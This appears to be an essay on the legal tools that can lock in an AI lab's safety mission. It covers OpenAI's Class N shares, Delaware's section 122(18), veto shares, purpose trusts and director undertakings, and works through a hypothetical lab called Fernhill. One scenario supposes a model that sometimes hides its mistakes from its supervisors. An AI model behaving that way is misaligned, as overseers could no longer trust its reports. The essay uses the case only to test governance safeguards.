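The Foundation keeps its six consent rights and its power to appoint directors only as long as it holds its Class N shares. Paragraph 2 of the memorandum leaves the decision to relinquish those shares "in the control of the NFP Board", meaning the Foundation's directors. They could therefore end the Foundation's control and all its vetoes in a single vote. In May 2025 OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit's control of the company would "not change".

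The Foundation's directors would need to argue that giving up the Class N shares served the mission, and an attorney general could sue if the argument was bad. They would probably have to give California 21 days' notice, because losing the shares looks like a change of control. But the list of events that require notice does not mention surrendering the shares, so the Foundation's lawyers could dispute whether it counts. Delaware might have a better argument than California, because its published summary of its conditions says the nonprofit will keep control, without a "so long as" qualifier.

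The Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake in ordinary shares and still choose the board, as Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*. This protects the mission well, because new share sales cannot dilute the Class N rights. It also means that a future board could give up control for reasons other than the Foundation's need for money, such as investors' dislike of the arrangement before a stock-market listing. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract would both survive a listing.

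The safety committee's contract may have a similar gap. The memorandum states that OpenAI Group cannot end its agreement to supply the Foundation with staff and resources unless the Foundation consents in writing. It includes no such statement about the contract that gives the committee its approval right over safety matters. That contract may itself require the Foundation's consent, but OpenAI has not published it.

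The OpenAI Foundation could close the larger gap by amending its own certificate to allow transfer of the Class N shares only to another charity with the same mission, and only with the written consent of both attorneys general. A board that intends to keep control would lose nothing by making this change.

### What Delaware allows a board to sign away

Delaware law gives the board authority to run a company, and judges have long been wary of contracts that hand this authority to someone else. The leading recent case concerned an agreement between the investment bank Moelis & Company and its founder, which gave him rights over many of the board's decisions. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery struck down several of the agreement's terms because they gave him powers that the law reserves for directors.

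Delaware's legislature responded the same year by adding section 122(18) to the state's *General Corporation Law*. A company can now promise a current or future stockholder that it will not take certain actions, that it will get the approval of a named person or body before taking them, or that its directors will or will not act in a particular way. The law firm Baker Donelson says the section also covers older agreements, but not lawsuits that had ended or were pending when it took effect.

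*Moelis* was pending, so the old law still governed it. On January 20, 2026, Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the lower court's ruling without deciding whether the founder's rights had been lawful. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (2026) that the court reasoned the bank could have put the same terms in its certificate. That made the agreement "voidable" rather than void from the start, meaning that a timely challenge might defeat it. The pension fund sued after nine years, about six years too late. The law firm Cooley (2026) expects the reversal to make such agreements harder for shareholders to attack.

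A lab can therefore bind its later boards by contract much more safely than it could in early 2024, but three limits remain:

- The other party must be a stockholder, or about to become one. A university or campaign group would need to own at least one share. The body whose approval the company has to seek apparently need not own any.
- A promise is unenforceable if it conflicts with the certificate, or if Delaware law would forbid the same term in a certificate.
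- Shareholders can still sue directors who follow the contract. Jenner & Block warns that actions taken under these agreements remain open to challenge as breaches of fiduciary duty.

Because of the last limit, a promise about procedure is safer than a promise about results. If a board agrees never to release a certain kind of model, it may face a lawsuit when new evidence shows the model to be harmless. The board can still respond to that evidence if it has agreed only to get a safety body's approval before releasing the model.

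The certificate is the best place for the most important rules, since a contract cannot override it. The Delaware Court of Chancery has explained in an opinion that directors must pursue the purpose in their company's certificate and "cannot pick another path simply because they prefer it". Section 124 may give such a clause more force. Any stockholder can use it to ask a court to stop a company from acting beyond its powers, and Delaware's attorney general can use it to ask a court to stop unauthorised business. If a certificate took away the company's power to release a model that its safety committee had halted, the attorney general might be able to have a court block the release, even at an ordinary PBC. Nobody seems to have tried this, and a judge might decide that the section covers only what business a company is in.

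Binding the OpenAI Foundation's own board depends on the state's power over charities. Section 122(18) does not help, because a nonprofit has no stockholders to make promises to.

### Outsiders who can sue or refuse

The Ben & Jerry's case shows the strength and limits of a contract. When Unilever bought the company, it promised not to stop the independent board from doing its job. According to Fried and Reiter, the two sides agreed in advance that a breach would cause irreparable damage and entitle Ben & Jerry's to a court order. This was a valuable concession because plaintiffs often struggle to prove irreparable damage. But the board sued in July 2022, after Unilever had given the Israeli business away. The contract would have worked better if it had required Unilever to give 60 days' notice before any such deal, so that a judge could review it first.

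The holder of a veto share can block a change without first going to court. Section 151 of the Delaware Code lets a company create a class of stock with almost any voting rights, so a lab could issue one share that earns nothing but whose holder must approve certain changes. The German search engine Ecosia did something similar in 2018, when it gave a foundation a veto over any sale of the company or payout of its profits.

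The list of decisions that need the holder's vote has to cover workarounds. Directors who cannot sell a company may be able to license its models to a sister company and move the engineers there. OpenAI's nonprofit approved roughly this kind of transfer after 2019, when its employees and nearly all its intellectual property went to the commercial arm. The nonprofit's certificate could stay the same while most of what it governed moved elsewhere.

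A purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of particular people, can hold such a share. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is one, according to the Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site. Anthropic chose itself and some groups of its stockholders as the trust's enforcers. A retired judge or a university law clinic would serve the mission better, because neither would gain financially if the trustees were timid. The enforcer would need a right to see the trustees' records and a budget the company cannot cut. It should not vote on the trustees' decisions, because that would make it a second set of trustees.

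### Promises from each new director

If a director promises "the public" to put safety first, no member of the public can enforce the promise in court. The promise may still be useful evidence about the director, but it does little to bind them. A public undertaking should therefore name somebody who can sue, such as the holder of a veto share, and commit the director to things that a judge can check.

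An undertaking such as "I will always vote for safety" is vague, and a director may not lawfully promise away their judgement on future votes. A better undertaking commits the director to read the testers' report before voting on a release, to let the company publish their vote if the board overrules the safety committee, and to answer the veto holder's questions in person once a year.

Delaware lets a company's certificate set qualifications for its directors, so the certificate could require every director to sign before taking office. Allies of a future chief executive could not then avoid signing. If the requirement is only in the bylaws, the board can usually remove it quickly.

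A preset trigger makes a director's decision public without anyone having to demand it. When British inflation moves more than one percentage point away from its 2% target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why. The letter carries no penalty, and governors have kept their jobs after writing many of them, but economists can compare each explanation with what happened next. A similar rule at an AI lab could require the board to publish its reasons whenever it overrides its safety committee.

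The trigger can fail if nobody records the event that sets it off. A chief executive might learn privately that the committee will object, and pressure its members until they only "note concerns". The trigger should therefore also cover any release that goes ahead while a committee member's written objection is unresolved.

### A package for an invented lab

Suppose a Delaware PBC called Fernhill is worth $50 billion and still private. Its seven directors want their safety rules to outlast them, so they adopt the following package:

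1. **Certificate.** The mission takes up two sentences, one of which commits Fernhill to publish its research so that everyone can benefit. If the safety committee votes to halt a release, five of the seven directors must vote to override it.
2. **Trigger.** The company may release the model only 30 days after it publishes the override, with each director's vote, the board's reasons and the committee's reply. It can leave out details that would help attackers.
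3. **Veto share.** A small charity holds one share. Three outside institutions each choose one of its trustees for a single six-year term. The charity must approve any change to this package, any merger or move to another state, any new shares that elect directors, and any sale or exclusive licence of Fernhill's main models. It can pass the share only to a charity with the same purpose.
4. **Contract.** Under section 122(18), the charity can see how the safety committee voted and can ask a court to enforce the rules.
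5. **Undertaking.** Nobody can become a director without signing the promises described above.
6. **Changing the mission.** The board must approve a change twice, six months apart, and the charity must agree. Each draft is public.

Fernhill gives the charity $40 million at the start, and a later board cannot take it back. At 4% a year, the gift yields $1.6 million, enough for a few staff and a good lawyer. The gift is less than 0.1% of the company's value.

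### A stock-market listing

Three years later, Fernhill, still worth $50 billion, prepares to go public. The package comes under the most pressure at this point. Companies usually adopt a new certificate when they list, which gives lawyers a chance to remove whatever investors dislike. The bankers tell Fernhill's directors that the veto share will lower the price by 3%. If they are right, the existing shareholders' stakes will be worth $1.5 billion less on paper, nearly forty times what the company gave the charity.

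The new certificate would change the package, so it needs the charity's consent. When the charity refuses to drop the veto, the bankers propose a compromise in which the share expires after ten years, as founders' extra votes do at some listed companies. The charity should refuse that too, because a hostile board could wait for the share to expire. Fernhill could probably still list with the veto in place. Anthropic's investors bought shares in a company whose trust and founders can outvote them, although by then the trust alone chose a smaller share of the board than Anthropic had planned.

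Once Fernhill is public, the package becomes somewhat safer. The prospectus describes it, so a shareholder has only a few years to challenge the contract before a court is likely to rule, as in *Moelis*, that the challenge is too late. If directors quietly stop following the rules, investors can accuse the company of misleading them.

### A chief executive who appoints allies

Over the next four years, Fernhill's chief executive fills five of the seven board seats with friends. All of them sign the undertaking, and some believe in it. When the safety committee later votes to halt a model that sometimes hides its mistakes from the people supervising it, the board overrides the committee by five votes to two.

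Fernhill has to publish the override and wait 30 days. Customers, staff and regulators read the committee's reply, and the two dissenters can defend themselves in public without leaking anything. If the chief executive releases the model early, the charity can ask a judge for an order the same day. But if none of the five allies changes position during the 30 days, the release is lawful and the charity cannot stop it.

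A threshold of six votes would have let the two dissenters block the release, but it would also have let any two directors keep a harmless model off the market indefinitely. Fernhill's founders chose five because they feared a stubborn minority.

The chief executive's better plan is to put allies on the safety committee, so that it never votes to halt anything and never sets off the trigger. Nothing in the package prevents this. Fernhill should have let the charity choose one of the committee's members, whose written objection would be enough to require publication and the 30-day wait. This would give an outsider the power to delay every release by a month, which many investors would find hard to accept. Limiting that member to two objections a year would make this power easier to accept and encourage the member to save objections for serious cases.

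### A mission that has become outdated

By 2036, Fernhill's researchers can write papers that would help a small group make a dangerous virus. The founders' promise to publish research now looks reckless, and the board wants to remove it.

OpenAI's founders made a similar promise in the nonprofit's 2015 certificate, which committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The words "when applicable" left room for judgement. A stricter promise, with a veto holder devoted to openness, might have forced later directors to give powerful models to anyone who asked. Changing a mission also doesn't always weaken it. Anthropic's switch to the "long term benefit of humanity", which Willison found in its filings, arguably made its purpose more relevant to safety.

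Fernhill's procedure takes at least six months, which is too long if a dangerous paper is due out next week. The package needs an emergency rule that lets the safety committee suspend publication while the board and the charity consider the change. The rule should allow only measures that add caution, because otherwise a board could declare an emergency and suspend the override rule.

If the board can tighten the safety rules freely but needs the charity's consent to loosen them, the charity should decide which of the two a change does, because a board that wants less scrutiny can nearly always describe it as more security. People will disagree about which changes tighten the rules. For example, ending publication keeps recipes away from attackers, but it also prevents outside scientists from checking Fernhill's claims about its own models.

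If the charity refuses a change that nearly everyone else thinks necessary, Fernhill needs a way to make it anyway. Charity law has a doctrine called *cy-près*, which lets a judge redirect a gift whose original purpose has become impossible or impractical. Fernhill could write a similar test into its certificate and let a panel of three retired judges apply it. The panel should consider whether the original purpose still makes sense, not whether it has become expensive. Otherwise a future board would argue that safety was outdated because rivals had stopped paying for it.

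### How much to lock in

The case for flexibility is strong because AI changes so fast. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, but it released the model that November. If a lab had entrenched a ban on models that can write convincing news articles, it would now have nothing to sell, and its customers would have gone to a much less careful company.

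Dorff and Whitmer wanted OpenAI to put more detail in its certificate about what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. They are right that a vague mission lets directors justify almost anything. But a detailed definition from 2025 would already be partly out of date, and directors who find a rule absurd learn to work around it, including the parts that still make sense. The detail would be more useful in a separate safety policy. The certificate could require the board to have such a policy, publish every change to it and follow the version in force. Fernhill's charity could comment publicly on each revision but not veto it.

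Rules about who decides, what they must read first and what they must publish stay useful longer than technical limits do. A requirement that directors read the testers' report would have made sense for GPT-2 and will probably make sense for whatever replaces today's models.

The charity's trustees will also have successors, who may become lazy, friendly with the company or devoted to a cause of their own. Fried and Reiter have this worry about any guardian. Entrenchment cannot remove the risk, but it can make the mission depend on two groups chosen by different people, so that the mission is lost only if both groups fail. A lab that can afford only one of Fernhill's six measures should therefore start with the veto share and let outsiders choose who holds it.
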